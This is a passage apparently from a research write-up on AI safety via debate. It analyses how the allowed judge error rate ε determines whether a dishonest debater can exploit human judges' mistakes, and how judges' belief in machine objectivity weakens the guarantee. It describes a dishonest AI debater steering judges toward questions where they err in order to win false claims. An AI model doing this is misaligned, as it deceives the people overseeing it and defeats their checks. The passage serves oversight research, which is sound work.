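The protection weakens quickly as errors become more common. If people are wrong about 10% of questions and the protocol allows for that, Bob can take control of 20 topics, so Alice needs 21 separate arguments, which few true claims have. If the protocol keeps ε at 1% when the real error rate is 10%, true claims can still win, but so can false ones, because Bob can neutralize only a tenth of the errors that Alice might exploit.

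Choosing ε is therefore important, and difficult without an answer key. Developers could give a sample of questions to a larger, more expert team with more time, and measure how often its answers differ from the judges'. The sample should include the unusual questions that trained debaters steer towards as well as everyday ones. Developers could also raise ε until the protocol stops producing useful work and then lower it slightly, but that would show how much protection is practical, not how much they need. *Can we trust the judge* proposes testing debate protocols on people with techniques from cognitive science, which could help to locate the judges' errors.

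A belief in machine objectivity fits the assumption badly if it affects a judge's answer to every question on which an AI has argued, because her errors would not be confined to a few topics that Bob could take over. The proposal is more likely to work if the person answering sees only the question, for example whether a passage supports a sentence, and doesn't know that an AI is involved or which answer it is arguing for. H's only input is a question, so the guarantee covers a human judge only to the extent that the protocol can limit her to the question too.
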